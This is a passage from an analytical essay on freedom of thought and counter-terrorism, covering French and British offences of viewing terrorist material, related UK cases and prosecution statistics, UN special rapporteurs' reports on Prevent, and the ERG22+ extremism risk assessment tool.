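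Adding the adherence requirement arguably made the offence worse for freedom of thought. Suppose two neighbours watch the same execution videos every week, and neither is a journalist or a researcher. One tells a friend that he agrees with the killers, and the other says nothing. Under the first version of the law, both could go to prison. Under the second, only the one who expressed agreement could, so an opinion would turn a lawful habit into a crime. Legislators could reply, correctly, that the law required an outward manifestation and did not punish silent belief. The Council did not address the point. It decided the case on freedom of communication and found it unnecessary to examine David P.'s other arguments.

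Human Rights Watch's *French Legislators Rebuked for Seeking to Criminalize Online Browsing* (2017) welcomed the result and noted that France already had extensive laws against people who use the internet to incite violence. *La seconde mort constitutionnelle du délit de consultation habituelle de sites terroristes* (Gogorza and de Lamy, 2018) observed that the new version of the offence failed for the same reasons as the old one. Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale then proposed an amendment to write the offence into the Constitution, this time without mentioning adherence, but it did not become law.

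The two decisions bind French authorities and have no legal force in Britain. They also give readers only limited protection. French prosecutors can still use a person's browsing as one element of the offence of preparing an attack, and the Council found the new offence unnecessary partly because the state could already watch readers closely. A country with weaker surveillance powers might more easily show that it needed such a law. It would still have to answer the argument on proportionality, which does not depend on what the police can do.

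### From three clicks to one

In October 2017, between the two French decisions, the British government announced that it would extend section 58 to people who repeatedly viewed terrorist material online. The offence already covered downloading a manual, but it did not clearly cover reading one on a website or streaming a bomb-making video, because the viewer might never possess a record of it. Ministers regarded this as a gap that new technology had opened, since someone who streams a video learns as much as someone who saves it.

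The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Bill, introduced in June 2018, would have applied to anyone who viewed such material three or more times. The "three clicks" rule, as it became known, was meant to spare people who came across a manual by accident. But the number had no obvious connection with danger, since a bomber might need to read his instructions only once and a bored teenager might open three files in an afternoon.

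Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, objected in July 2018 that the clause interfered with the right to receive information and did not require any intention to cause harm. It feared that the offence would catch journalists, academics and people who were just curious, and wanted the clause removed or limited to viewers with a terrorist purpose. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, raised similar concerns in a letter to the government the same month. The committee's report and her letter were both advisory, and their objections concerned the qualified right to seek and receive information more than the absolute right to hold a belief.

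The government replied that the defence of reasonable excuse would protect people with a proper reason to look, and that prosecutors would have to disprove an excuse once a defendant had raised it. It did not accept a requirement of terrorist purpose. In September 2018 it replaced the three-clicks test with a rule under which a single viewing was enough. In exchange, ministers made the defence clearer, first for people who did not know what they were opening and later, in the House of Lords, for journalists and academic researchers.

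### What the 2019 Act changed

Since 12 April 2019, section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* has applied to a person who "views, or otherwise accesses" a relevant document or record online. The amendments also confirmed that downloading counts as making a record and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15. The prosecution still does not have to prove a terrorist purpose.

The Act now names three circumstances that count as a reasonable excuse. One is that the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained or was likely to contain information useful to terrorists. The other two are that the person acted for work as a journalist, or for academic research. The list is not exhaustive, so a jury can still accept a different excuse.

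The ignorance excuse matters more for viewing than for possession, because a reader often cannot know what a page contains until he opens it, while someone who has kept a file for a year has had time to find out what it contains. If a reader clicks a misleading link and closes the page at once, the excuse should protect him. It is less certain to protect someone who follows a link from an extremist forum, because a jury may think he had reason to believe the page would contain instructions.

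Parliament also recognised in statute much the same readers as the French legislators had, those who inform the public and those who do research. A retired engineer who is curious about how a particular bomb worked has no such recognition, so he must persuade a jury that his curiosity was reasonable, or at least leave the jury unsure.

### One evening's reading in two countries

A student watches execution videos on a jihadist website every evening for a week. On the last evening he also opens a bomb-making manual in his browser, reads it for five minutes and closes it.

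In France, his visits to the website would not be enough to convict him, even if he told his friends that he admired the killers. The police could still monitor him, and they could use the visits as evidence if he began to collect chemicals for an attack. In Britain, section 58 would not cover the videos unless they also gave practical help. But viewing the manual for even five minutes would be an offence unless he had a reasonable excuse.

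The British law is narrower in one way than the law France rejected, since it covers instructions and leaves people free to read about ideas. But France's Constitutional Council thought it disproportionate to imprison a reader without proof that he intended to commit terrorism, while Britain's Parliament required no such proof and allowed a sentence more than seven times as long.

Judges have also disagreed about vague exemptions. The Constitutional Council found the French offence unconstitutional partly because the scope of its exemption was uncertain. The European Court of Human Rights had earlier treated the open-ended defence of reasonable excuse as a reason to uphold section 58 in Jobe's case. A person convicted only of viewing would have a stronger case than Jobe, because he could argue that his act was less serious and the possible punishment heavier. But the defence is still available,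 and that and the narrower range of material would both count against him.

### Dunleavy's excuse

Paul Dunleavy, from Rugby, was 16 when he committed his offences between April and September 2019, according to a University of Southampton list of children prosecuted for terrorism. The list connects him with Feuerkrieg Division, an online neo-Nazi group. He admitted nine section 58 counts over documents about building homemade firearms. ITV News' *Teenager sentenced for preparing acts of terrorism* (2020) reports that a jury also convicted him of preparing terrorist acts, although he told the court he had not intended any. The sentencing judge accepted that autism had led to "an obsessional interest in firearms", but found that extreme right-wing ideology lay behind his actions.

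Dunleavy sought permission to appeal against all ten convictions. The trial court had refused to let him rely on reasonable excuse and had excluded a psychological report on how autism might affect his understanding of other people's intentions. The Court of Appeal refused permission in January 2021, according to Casemine's summary of the ruling, *Limitation of Reasonable Excuse Defence in Terrorism Offences*. The judges found the report too general because it described common features of autism without connecting them to his actions. They applied the objective test from *R v G* and agreed that nothing in his circumstances could amount to a reasonable excuse, particularly as he had meant to share the documents on extremist forums.

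Because Dunleavy planned to share the documents, his case decides less about people who only read them. An autistic teenager who collected the same files out of fascination and showed them to nobody would have a better argument than Dunleavy. But he would have to show that his reason was objectively reasonable, and *R v G* suggests that a medical explanation for an unreasonable choice is not enough. A more specific psychological report might be admissible without giving him a defence.

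Courts do take such conditions into account when sentencing. MW was 16 when he committed three section 58 offences and three of spreading terrorist publications. After considering new psychiatric reports that diagnosed autism, the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence and overturned the finding that he was dangerous, according to Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Court of Appeal* (2025). This helps a young defendant considerably, but he still has a conviction for a terrorism offence.

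### The case for protecting self-education

English law sometimes treats people who make explosives more leniently than people who read about them. Copeland, a man with autism, had made a small quantity of the explosive HMTD in a garden shed. The Independent reported that he had also filmed himself testing other devices, kept explosives manuals on his computer and told the police about his obsessive interest. The law on explosives gives a defence to someone who has them for a "lawful object", and in 2020 a majority of the Supreme Court held that experimenting to educate oneself could qualify.

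Kajsa Dinesson compares the two cases in *(Un)reasonable excuses* and argues that the lawful object defence she proposes for section 58 should recognise self-education. She pays particular attention to autistic defendants, whose intense interests can look sinister to a jury. The present law also seems odd if Copeland could defend mixing the chemicals as self-education while someone who only read the recipe cannot be sure of the same defence.

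In *Any Excuse for Certainty*, Newman and Middleton similarly compare section 58 with a public order offence that uses the same defence, and argue that Parliament's vague wording has given judges too much latitude and left the law dangerously uncertain. The 2019 amendments partly meet this criticism by naming some excuses, but do not help the private reader Dinesson has in mind.

The main objection to a self-education defence is that a plotter could claim it too, much as he could have claimed curiosity under *K*. Prosecutors could still charge him with preparing an attack or with possessing an article for a terrorist purpose, but they would need evidence of his purpose, which they may not have. Courts could also limit the defence, just as the Court of Appeal in *R v Flint and Holmes* (2020) restricted the lawful object defence where the materials carried obvious risks. Dinesson's proposal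 would probably let some dangerous people escape this charge, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many harmless readers the present law convicts.

### How often prosecutors use section 58

The official figures are not detailed enough to answer that question. In the most recent count, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reports that prosecutors in England and Wales proceeded against 86 people for terrorism-related offences in 2024, equalling the record set in 2017 (Hall, 2026). Possessing or collecting terrorist manuals was the principal offence for eight of them. Only two acquittals were recorded across all the terrorism cases, but Hall does not give a separate conviction rate for section 58.

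The figure of eight is an undercount because it leaves out anyone who also faced a more serious charge. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, was also guilty under section 58 of having an al-Qaeda training manual. Hall says his attack was not terrorism. Defenders of the British approach can point to this case, since a law that required a terrorist purpose might not have applied to a man obsessed with violence who had no cause. But the police found the manual only after the murders, so the offence did nothing to prevent them.

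More recent figures count arrests, which are a different measure. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) records 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, of which 2,779 were linked to support for Palestine Action, a protest group the government banned that July. The remaining 255 were only slightly more than the year before, so the jump in the total provides almost no information about people who read manuals.

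Hall's count does not separate children from adults either. He does link the record 22 non-custodial sentences for terrorism in the year to March 2024 to the presence of children among the defendants, and he describes autism and poor mental health as remarkably widespread among offenders. Young people are still prosecuted under section 58. In October 2025 Mohammad Shafiq pleaded guilty to four offences of collecting terrorist information, committed when he was 17 and 18. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Mohammad Shafiq* records that the Attorney General asked for permission to challenge his sentence as too lenient.

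The material in these cases varies a good deal. Oliver Bel, aged 25, received two years' custody in 2021 for possessing *The Anarchist's Cookbook*, according to Crimeline's *Bel [2021] EWCA Crim 1461*. In *R v Sinead Clarke* (2023), the Crown Court in Northern Ireland considered seven handwritten or printed notes that gave the names and addresses of nine people and accused them of drug dealing and antisocial behaviour. Clarke's lawyers accepted that the notes fell within section 58, so only her excuse was in dispute.

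Hall is also concerned that the offence has become a model for other laws. A border security bill copied it for use against organised immigration crime. He warned that exceptional counter-terrorism measures may become routine in ordinary criminal law, where no independent reviewer monitors how officials use them.

### Manuals written by chatbots

People can now ask an AI chatbot for instructions instead of finding a manual that somebody else has written. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, concluded that section 58 covers information obtained this way, such as advice on how to drive a vehicle into people on a bridge. The offence would also cover possession of an AI model specially adapted to give such advice, even though the model would produce precise instructions only after a user asked it questions.

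Hall thought that the viewing offence would not apply to every interaction with a model, and that prosecutors might struggle to prove that a user possessed a whole model he had only used remotely. He also doubted that someone who taught himself terrorist methods with a general-purpose chatbot would commit the separate offence of receiving terrorist training, because another person must provide the training.

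## What UN rapporteurs concluded, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, four UN special rapporteurs wrote five reports that are relevant to Prevent or section 58. They could discuss questions that the judges in Butt's case never reached, because a rapporteur does not need a victim or a lawyer who chooses to argue the point. However, their conclusions are only advice, and just one of the five reports is mainly about Britain. The other four discuss states in general and mention Britain in passing, often in a footnote, or not at all.

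### Teachers as watchdogs

Ben Emmerson was the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights when many governments were setting up programmes against "violent extremism". In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection of human rights*, Emmerson (2016) objected that the term had no agreed definition. Australia and Norway defined it by the use or support of violence. Britain defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to fundamental values, which he cited as an example of how broadly states approached the subject (para. 12). He warned that laws and policies based on such a loose term might endanger human rights even more than those based on the word "terrorism" (para. 35).

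In paragraph 38 Emmerson wrote that states should never criminalise people for holding or peacefully expressing "extreme" views, unless those views are associated with violence or crime. English law already respected this principle for people who merely owned propaganda, because *R v K* had excluded propaganda from section 58. It is less clear whether the principle protects someone who owns a bomb-making manual, since the manual concerns violence even if its owner has no violent plans. In paragraph 37 Emmerson said that offences far removed from any violent act can violate freedom of thought as well as freedom of expression, religion and belief. He listed these rights together without explaining how such an offence would violate freedom of thought in particular.

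He was more specific about schools. Paragraph 45 concerns "some States" that had placed a legal duty on public bodies to help identify people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. He was plainly describing Britain's Prevent duty. He did not name Britain there, but most of his footnotes cite British news stories and campaigners. He thought educators should not have to act as watchdogs or intelligence officers. Pupils might censor themselves, and teachers might avoid difficult subjects or report pupils needlessly for fear of sanctions.

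Emmerson was mostly making a prediction, since the duty was less than a year old when he wrote. He did have some figures on Channel, taken from BBC radio programmes. About 7,000 people had been referred for possible mentoring, and panels had decided that 80% of them did not need it. Police figures showed referrals of 415 children under 10 and 1,400 aged 11 to 15 between April 2012 and December 2015. Critics can read the 80% as a measure of needless reporting, while the Home Office can answer that the panels were doing their job by turning those cases away. Either way, the problem has lasted, because most referrals of children still close without progressing.

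Emmerson accepted in paragraph 39 that governments face a real difficulty with speech that prepares the ground for violence without calling for it. He also said in paragraph 28 that states should encourage civil society organisations to take part in the fight against extremism, as Britain's counter-extremism strategy had done.

### Four days in England

Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on peaceful assembly and association, visited England from 18 to 21 April 2016. According to *Country visit*, a page on his website, he told a press conference on the last day that Britain took its role as a leader in human rights seriously, but that a series of measures was closing the space for civil society.

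Kiai (2017), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom of peaceful assembly*, agreed with campaigners that Prevent was "inherently flawed". This is the strongest criticism of Prevent by name in any of the five reports. He argued that the guidance to schools was so unclear that nobody could predict how a school would apply it (paragraph 10). He also criticised the official indicators of risk as too broad (paragraph 11). They included changing one's style of dress to fit in with a group and having occupational skills that could enable terrorism, so a laboratory technician who joined a strict mosque and began to dress like its other members might have matched two. Finally, he objected that the strategy linked extremism to terrorism almost automatically, although British law distinguishes them (paragraph 12).

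The English courts later partly answered the last of these points. They read the guidance as covering only extremism that risks drawing people into terrorism, so officials cannot assume that link in every case. This does little to resolve the other two points, because a teacher still has to guess which pupils the guidance covers.

Kiai's evidence about how Prevent worked in practice was weaker than his analysis of the guidance. Students, activists and members of faith groups told him "countless anecdotes" of racial and religious profiling. The most detailed one he recounted, in paragraph 9, concerned a 17-year-old who had worn a Palestine badge and scarf and handed out leaflets at school. After a referral, two police officers questioned the boy at home about his views on Israel and the Middle East. The school denied that the badge was the reason but gave no other. Kiai also met the Home Office,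 the police and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, but he could not establish in a four-day visit how typical the boy's experience was.

In paragraph 13 he reported that some families were afraid to discuss even the harm terrorism does, in case their children repeated the conversation at school and someone misunderstood. Butt could not use such fears in court because they were other people's. A rapporteur can consider them, but nobody cross-examined the families or asked how many others felt the same.

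Kiai came closest to the subject of thought when he discussed a bill that the government announced in 2015 but never introduced. It might have allowed civil orders to ban non-violent extremist groups and restrain individuals, with a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial. In paragraph 16 he wrote that it was hard to define a "non-violent extremist" without "policing thought and opinion". This remark was about the bill and applies only in part to Prevent, which also relies on the idea of non-violent extremism, because a Channel panel cannot ban a group or order anyone to stop speaking.

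Freedom of thought was outside Kiai's mandate. He recommended that Britain invite the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief to make an official visit.

### Extreme opinions as a warning sign

Ahmed Shaheed was the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, and later wrote the UN's first full report on freedom of thought. *Elimination of all forms of religious intolerance* (Shaheed, 2018) examined how measures against violent extremism affected religion. It did not mention Britain.

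In paragraph 27 he said that security measures should focus on what people do, not on their opinions or beliefs. Before taking any punitive step, a state should have clear evidence that the person has incited violence or discrimination, or has tangibly undermined other people's rights. The word "punitive" matters for Prevent because the government would say that offering someone mentoring is not a punishment. In the same paragraph he said that states must create conditions in which people challenge and discredit extremist narratives, so he did not expect governments to be neutral about extremist ideas.

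Shaheed also rejected the theory behind many of these programmes, writing in paragraph 26 that there is no empirical evidence of a predictable progression from extremist thinking to violent acts. A year earlier, Mr Justice Ouseley had accepted that non-violent extremism could draw people into terrorism, although ministers had given him no statistics. The two positions are compatible, because Ouseley needed only to believe that this happens to some people, while Shaheed denied that anyone could predict which ones. If both are right, a government has a reason to worry about extremist ideas in general but very little basis for treating a particular person as dangerous because he holds them.

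His most direct statement about thought is in paragraph 43. He wrote that several programmes were based on the idea of limiting the forum internum, and that attempts to "police" it may amount to indirect coercion and violate the absolute prohibition on intruding into it. He named no programme and did not say how to tell when one had violated the prohibition, so the paragraph is better read as a warning than as a finding against anyone.

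Paragraph 55 is more useful for judging Channel. Shaheed objected to states that appoint experts to decide the "authentic" interpretation of a religion, because people have a right to work out for themselves how to engage peacefully with their beliefs. Britain does not ban unapproved interpretations, but the Home Office does approve mentors who may challenge a person's "theological" thinking. A mentor who argues that the Quran forbids killing civilians is trying to prevent violence. Shaheed's objection starts to apply if the mentor also argues that a young man who advocates religious rule only by peaceful means should stop believing in it.

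### The "pre-terrorist" space

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin succeeded Emmerson as special rapporteur on counter-terrorism. Her 2020 United Nations report, *Human rights impact of policies and practices aimed at preventing and countering violent extremism*, contains the most developed argument against acting before a crime is committed. In paragraph 24 she said she was "profoundly concerned" that states were regulating thought and action in what officials call the "pre-criminal" space. She considered "pre-terrorist" the more accurate term.

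She began with ordinary criminal law, under which a court punishes a person for something he has done, usually after proving what he intended. The newer measures try to anticipate the act. According to paragraph 26, they target behaviour far removed from any attack and require no intention to commit one. Much of that behaviour is lawful speech or religious practice. She thought that officials, with no violent act yet to go on, often use stereotypes about religion, ethnicity and where people live to decide whom to suspect.

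Ní Aoláin's argument applies quite well to both British measures, although she did not name either in that passage. Section 58 does not require a terrorist purpose, and the Home Office says that Prevent works in the "non-criminal space". She had also objected to the viewing offence in her 2018 letter to the government. One reply is that prevention has to start before the crime, as it does with child abuse or gangs. That is a good reason to offer help early but a weaker one to imprison people early, so her argument is stronger against section 58 than against Prevent.

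Her second objection was to the word "extremism", which she wrote in paragraph 14 had "no purchase" in binding international law. A criminal offence defined by it would be incompatible with legal certainty, because people could not know in advance which opinions or activities it covered. A state could use it against any group it disliked. In paragraph 13 she gave the example of non-violent groups campaigning about the climate emergency, and her footnote cites a Guardian report from January 2020 that British counter-terrorism police had listed Extinction Rebellion as an extremist ideology.

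Britain has no crime of extremism, so her strongest criticism does not apply to Prevent. Her recommendation in paragraph 52(b) goes further and asks states to repeal provisions that regulate extremism in their "laws, policy, programmes or practice". That would cover the Prevent guidance, but legal certainty is a weaker argument for repealing guidance. The law needs precise wording when a person could go to prison for misunderstanding it. If a teacher misreads the guidance, a pupil may face a police inquiry and a record that lasts for years. This is serious, as II's case showed, but it is mainly a privacy problem.

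Paragraph 32 is about the teachers and doctors who have to look for "signs of radicalization". The rapporteur's footnote makes the link to Britain explicit by citing the Prevent duty guidance first. Her ethical objection was that patients and pupils confide in professionals whose main duty is to protect them, and may stop doing so if they think those professionals are also looking for terrorists. Her practical objection was that accurate identification is "largely unattainable" without a reliable scientific account of how people turn to violence. She was similarly sceptical of the formal risk tools that specialists use.

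The ethical objection is not decisive by itself. Doctors already break confidentiality to protect a child from abuse, for example, and most people accept this. But certain injuries are fairly good evidence that someone has harmed a child, while a patient's new anger about foreign policy is much weaker evidence of what the patient will do. Whether doctors should have to report therefore depends largely on the practical objection. The rapporteur said that the resulting over-reporting affects freedom of religion, freedom of expression and privacy, but did not list freedom of thought.

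She also thought that governments paid too much attention to religious ideology. In paragraph 19 she cited a UN Development Programme study of recruitment to violent extremist groups in Africa. Of the people interviewed, 51% gave religious reasons for joining, but 57% admitted they understood little or nothing of religious texts. For 71%, the final trigger for joining was something the government had done. These figures are weak evidence against Lord Carlile's "basic assertion" that extremism breeds terrorism, because they rely on people's own explanations of why they joined, and someone recruited in a conflict zone may have little in common with a British teenager who watches videos in his bedroom.

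After reviewing many national plans, Ní Aoláin said in paragraph 18 that Switzerland's had the strongest human rights framework, and that Austria, Canada, Finland and the United Kingdom had also meaningfully incorporated human rights into theirs as a key reference point. British officials can fairly cite this, but she was assessing what the plans contained. In paragraph 16 she complained that officials who said their programmes worked could show her little or no robust evaluation when pressed.

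### Punishing thoughts and inferring them

In his 2021 report, Shaheed proposed that freedom of thought has four parts: people need not reveal their thoughts, the state may not punish them for their thoughts, it may not impermissibly alter those thoughts, and it should foster an environment in which people can think freely. He presented this as a first attempt to set out the right in the UN system and asked the UN's human rights bodies to clarify it further, for instance in a new general comment.

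The ban on punishment, in paragraph 27, is the most secure of the four. It covers beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions that a person has not carried out, and it applies whether or not the authorities have identified the thought correctly. Otherwise, a prisoner would have to admit to the thought before he could complain, and Kang, who denied being a communist, would have had to give up that defence to claim his rights. Shaheed also wrote that private bodies as well as states may violate this part of the right, and that people urgently need clear protections as technology becomes better at decoding or inferring what they think.

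After this legal analysis, Shaheed set out the views of "diverse stakeholders" (paragraph 48), meaning the scholars, campaigners, companies and others he had consulted. Much of what he wrote about counter-terrorism comes in that part, so it does not have the same status as the legal analysis.

Paragraph 52 gives the view of scholars and activists that surveillance threatens freedom of thought when officials use it to infer what people think, or punish them for what it seems to reveal. According to this account, many states believe they can identify "extremist thinking" and intervene before anyone acts on it. Paragraph 53 names Britain as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Shaheed wrote that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the alliance intercepted private records from which its members could arguably infer thoughts. He did not say that British officials had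 made such inferences, and the passage is not about Prevent.

He also reported a suggestion that people under thorough surveillance change what they read and whom they meet, and eventually what they think. If so, the chilling effect would reach the forum internum, and lawyers could no longer treat it only as a problem of expression. A student who never reads about a banned movement because he expects someone to notice may never form a considered opinion of it. This effect would be very difficult to prove in court, though, since the student could not easily say what he would otherwise have thought.

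In paragraph 55, Shaheed wrote that precursor offences raise concerns for freedom of thought, and quoted a warning that such laws can move "seamlessly" from punishing terrorism to punishing extremist thoughts. He gave the example of states that seek to criminalise accessing any online content that may be of use to a terrorist. In a footnote, he cites section 58, a European Union directive, and Belgian and Dutch laws.

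This description of section 58 is rather loose, since it omits the reasonable excuse defence and the limits that the English courts have set on the kind of information covered. Shaheed also did not discuss the European Court's decision in Jobe's case. His footnote shows that a UN expert regarded section 58 as a cause for concern, but campaigners would overstate it by citing it as a finding that the offence violates freedom of thought.

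### Deradicalisation and Xinjiang

In paragraph 61, Shaheed wrote that some states reportedly violate freedom of thought when they coercively alter or punish thoughts that they consider harmful to national security, and gave "deradicalization" and "re-education" programmes as examples. His footnote cites Kang's case and the paragraphs in which Emmerson discussed at-risk programmes and reporting duties. Emmerson mentioned Channel in a footnote there, and this faint link is the only connection between Channel and Shaheed's paragraph.

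His own conclusion was more modest than the reports he relayed. He said that research had not shown whether these programmes change people's thoughts, but that states must still ensure the programmes do not amount to coercion under Article 18(2) of the Covenant. A programme that fails to change anyone's mind could still be unlawful, because the Human Rights Committee's general comment covers practices that are intended to coerce, whether or not they succeed.

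In paragraph 36 of the report, Shaheed suggested questions for distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. He asked about consent, the balance of power, whether a reasonable person would notice the attempt to influence them, and whether the influence was harmful. Channel does fairly well on concealment, since the professional who approaches a family must explain the programme's aims. A community project that secretly served a counter-terrorism purpose would do much worse. Ní Aoláin complained in paragraph 37 that organisers often disguise such projects as something unconnected with security, although she did not accuse Britain of this.

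The extreme case is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the authorities have detained Uighurs and other ethnic and religious minorities in "re-education" camps. Shaheed writes in paragraph 63 that the Chinese government reportedly promoted the camps as a way to "wash brains" and "cleanse hearts" of extreme religious ideologies. Civil society organisations reported that detainees had to attend weekly meetings, memorise and recite policy documents, and take Chinese lessons. Some sources said that officials also stayed in people's homes, where they promoted government policies and warned against "pan-Islamism" and "pan-Turkism". In paragraph 53 he adds that China reportedly used biometrics, digital surveillance and personal data to look for "extremist" or "unhealthy thought" before anyone acted on it. China has described the camps as vocational training centres.

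Shaheed was relaying the accounts of rights monitors and researchers here, not the results of his own investigation. In paragraph 29, Ní Aoláin noted that UN experts had themselves raised concerns about laws that permit arbitrary detention and "re-education" to counter extremism, and she cited a 2019 letter to China.

If these accounts are accurate, Xinjiang is an easy case under the Covenant. The state locked people up, chose them largely for their ethnicity and religion, and made them recite what it wanted them to believe. Channel panels detain nobody, and many people do not take up the support they offer. Critics who compare the two programmes usually have their purpose in mind, since officials in both countries look for dangerous beliefs before a crime and try to change them. The rapporteurs did not treat that purpose as unlawful in itself. Shaheed allowed for persuasion, and Ní Aoláin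 wrote in paragraph 33 that faith-based argument and critical thinking can be effective with recruiters, but she also rejected there the idea that a government may control what people believe through "targeted ideological or theological interventions". This leaves considerable doubt about whether a mentor who works for the state may argue about theology with someone who has consented.

### Whether the reports stretch an absolute right

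A British minister could fairly object that the rapporteurs sometimes use an absolute right to protect conduct, which the state may lawfully limit. Emmerson gave "holding" and "peacefully expressing" extreme views the same protection, though only the right to hold them is absolute. Ní Aoláin went further in paragraph 31, describing the "absolute right to freedom of belief" as allowing people to practise their religion in public. Later in the same paragraph, she stated the usual rule that a state may limit religious practice if the limit is necessary and proportionate. But in her recommendations she wrote that states should never criminalise religious practice, which is too broad because some practices seriously injure people. Shaheed was more careful in his 2018 report, noting in paragraph 77 that human rights law does not protect every act with a religious motive.

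The objection matters in practice. If reading a manual were part of the forum internum, no state could prohibit it, however dangerous the manual. Judges would be very unlikely to accept that, and would more probably define "thought" so narrowly that hardly anything qualified. People who really were in trouble for their beliefs might then have less protection than before.

In paragraph 19 of his 2021 report, Shaheed considered the argument that expressions of thought should share the absolute protection given to thought. He replied that this might unduly expand the right to freedom of thought and change the conditional nature of freedom of expression. He was similarly cautious about diaries and search histories in paragraph 16.

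There is a good answer to the objection, but it covers fewer cases than the rapporteurs' broader statements suggest. A state can target someone's beliefs by acting on his conduct. South Korea did this to Kang, and the Human Rights Committee found a violation of the article on thought and belief even though signing a statement is an outward act. A useful test is whether the authorities would have treated the person the same way if he had done the same thing but held different opinions. Section 58 passes this test as written, because the offence applies to anyone who has the manual. It may not always pass in practice, because prosecutors consider a suspect's outlook when deciding whom to charge.

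### Britain's replies and the treaty bodies

The rapporteurs' most practical request was for an independent review of Prevent. Kiai asked for one in paragraph 90(a), with a view to amending or repealing the strategy. He was repeating a call by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The UN committee monitors the treaty on children's rights, and its observations are also advisory.

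The government had already responded in the House of Lords in October 2016. Rights Watch (UK) (2017), the charity now called Rights & Security International, reported that ministers had carried out an internal review and concluded that Prevent should be "strengthened, not undermined". The charity noted that Prevent had no independent oversight because it lay outside the Independent Reviewer's remit. Kiai was troubled that the government had reportedly consulted nobody outside its own ranks. An internal review may well reach the right conclusion, but it could hardly reassure people who objected to officials judging their own programme.

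Britain responded to Kiai's report at the Human Rights Council on 7 June 2017. In its statement, *Human Rights Council 35: Freedom of peaceful assembly and of association* (2017), the UK government thanked him for his visit and report and said it was glad that his many meetings had been of benefit. Prevent Watch nevertheless lists, among the points documented by the UN special rapporteur on racism, that Britain had not responded to Kiai's findings. That complaint is fair only if it means that the government never answered his criticism of Prevent. According to the same summary, the racism rapporteur also criticised Prevent by name because it lacked workable definitions of "extremism" and "British values".

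Later that month the Council debated an amendment that would have removed every reference to "violent extremism conducive to terrorism" from a resolution on human rights and counter-terrorism. Britain opposed it. Its *Human Rights Council 35: Explanation of Vote* (2017) argued that the UN General Assembly had included violent extremism as an essential element in preventing terrorism. This is a reasonable answer to Emmerson, who had doubts about the term even with the word "violent" attached, but it does not answer Kiai, who complained that Prevent also covered people who were not violent.

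The Human Rights Committee had already addressed vague definitions in *General comment No. 34* (2011), which the rapporteurs cited repeatedly. The Committee told states to define offences such as "extremist activity" and "praising" terrorism clearly, so that they do not interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression. It was interpreting Article 19 of the Covenant and treated the problem as one of expression, a qualified right. Britain's 2024 definition of extremism, which refers to ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance, partly meets the concern about vagueness, though "intolerance" still leaves teachers much to interpret.

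## Whether radicalisation-risk assessments predict violence

Ní Aoláin doubted that teachers, doctors or even specialists could reliably identify future terrorists. If she was right, the case for acting before a crime is much weaker, because officials will mostly be acting on people who were never going to commit one.

Britain's best-known tool for judging this risk is the Extremism Risk Guidance, or ERG22+, a list of 22 factors that the prison and probation service in England and Wales has used since 2011. It informs decisions about parole, release, supervision and recall to prison. Channel used an adapted version for more than a decade.

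### The 22 factors

The ERG22+ relies on "structured professional judgement", in which the assessor considers a fixed list of factors but decides what each one means in the case at hand. This is a compromise between unaided clinical opinion, which varies between clinicians, and an actuarial scale, which adds up points to produce a score.

A psychologist or probation officer with two days' training interviews the offender, if he agrees to talk, and reads the files. The assessor then records each factor as strongly present, partly present or not present. Thirteen factors come under "engagement", which covers how someone became involved with an extremist group or cause. Six come under "intent", the mindset of a person who is ready to offend, and three under "capability". The assessor gives each of these three dimensions an overall rating. The plus sign in the name means that the assessor can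 also consider anything else that seems relevant.

Lloyd and Dean, the psychologists who developed the tool for the prison service, explained in *The development of structured guidelines for assessing risk in extremist offenders* (2015) why they separated engagement from intent. They thought it obvious that many people hold extreme beliefs without meaning to act on them, and that a terrorist can give up violence without giving up his cause. This distinction gives some protection to thought, because an assessor who follows it should not rate a prisoner as dangerous merely for what he still believes.

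However, most of the factors concern a person's inner life. They can be sorted by what they describe:

| What the factor describes | ERG22+ factors |
|---|---|
| Needs and feelings | Redressing injustice and expressing grievance; defending against threat; identity, meaning and belonging; status; excitement, comradeship or adventure; dominance |
| Beliefs, motives and aims | Political or moral motivation; opportunistic involvement; over-identification with a group or cause; "us and them" thinking; dehumanisation of the enemy; attitudes that justify offending; harmful means to an end; harmful end objectives |
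| Personal susceptibilities | Susceptibility to indoctrination; mental health |
| Circumstances | Family or friends who support extremist offending; transitional periods; group influence and control |
| Abilities and past conduct | Knowledge and skills; access to networks, funding and equipment; criminal history |

On this count, 14 of the 22 factors describe needs, feelings, beliefs, motives or aims. Only criminal history necessarily records something the person has done, although assessors often infer the other factors from what the person says and does. No factor refers directly to violence. Lloyd and Dean said this was because most people convicted of terrorist offences in the UK had no history of violence.

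Many of the engagement factors are also very common. A 16-year-old who has just changed schools, wants to belong, craves excitement and thinks the world is unjust would match four of them.

### From prisoners to pupils

Lloyd and Dean began with about 20 convicted extremists who were willing to discuss their offences. They compared what they learned with another researcher's findings on 12 offenders under supervision in London and with literature reviews, and produced a first list of 21 factors in 2009. By the time the prison service adopted the final version, they had accounts from more than 40 offenders, about 30% of the extremist offenders then in custody or on licence.

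Some prisoners refused to talk, and neither the prisoners nor the prison officials would accept tape recording, so others had no transcripts to analyse. Lloyd and Dean acknowledged this weakness and also warned that the tool mainly reflected British offenders influenced by al-Qaeda during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Despite these limits, the work corrected some official assumptions. Prison officials had typically treated everyone convicted under terrorism law as high risk because of the offence alone. The interviews also showed that none of the British al-Qaeda-influenced offenders wanted to establish Islamic government in the UK. A prisoner may therefore have been better off with an ERG22+ assessment than with the earlier blanket judgement.

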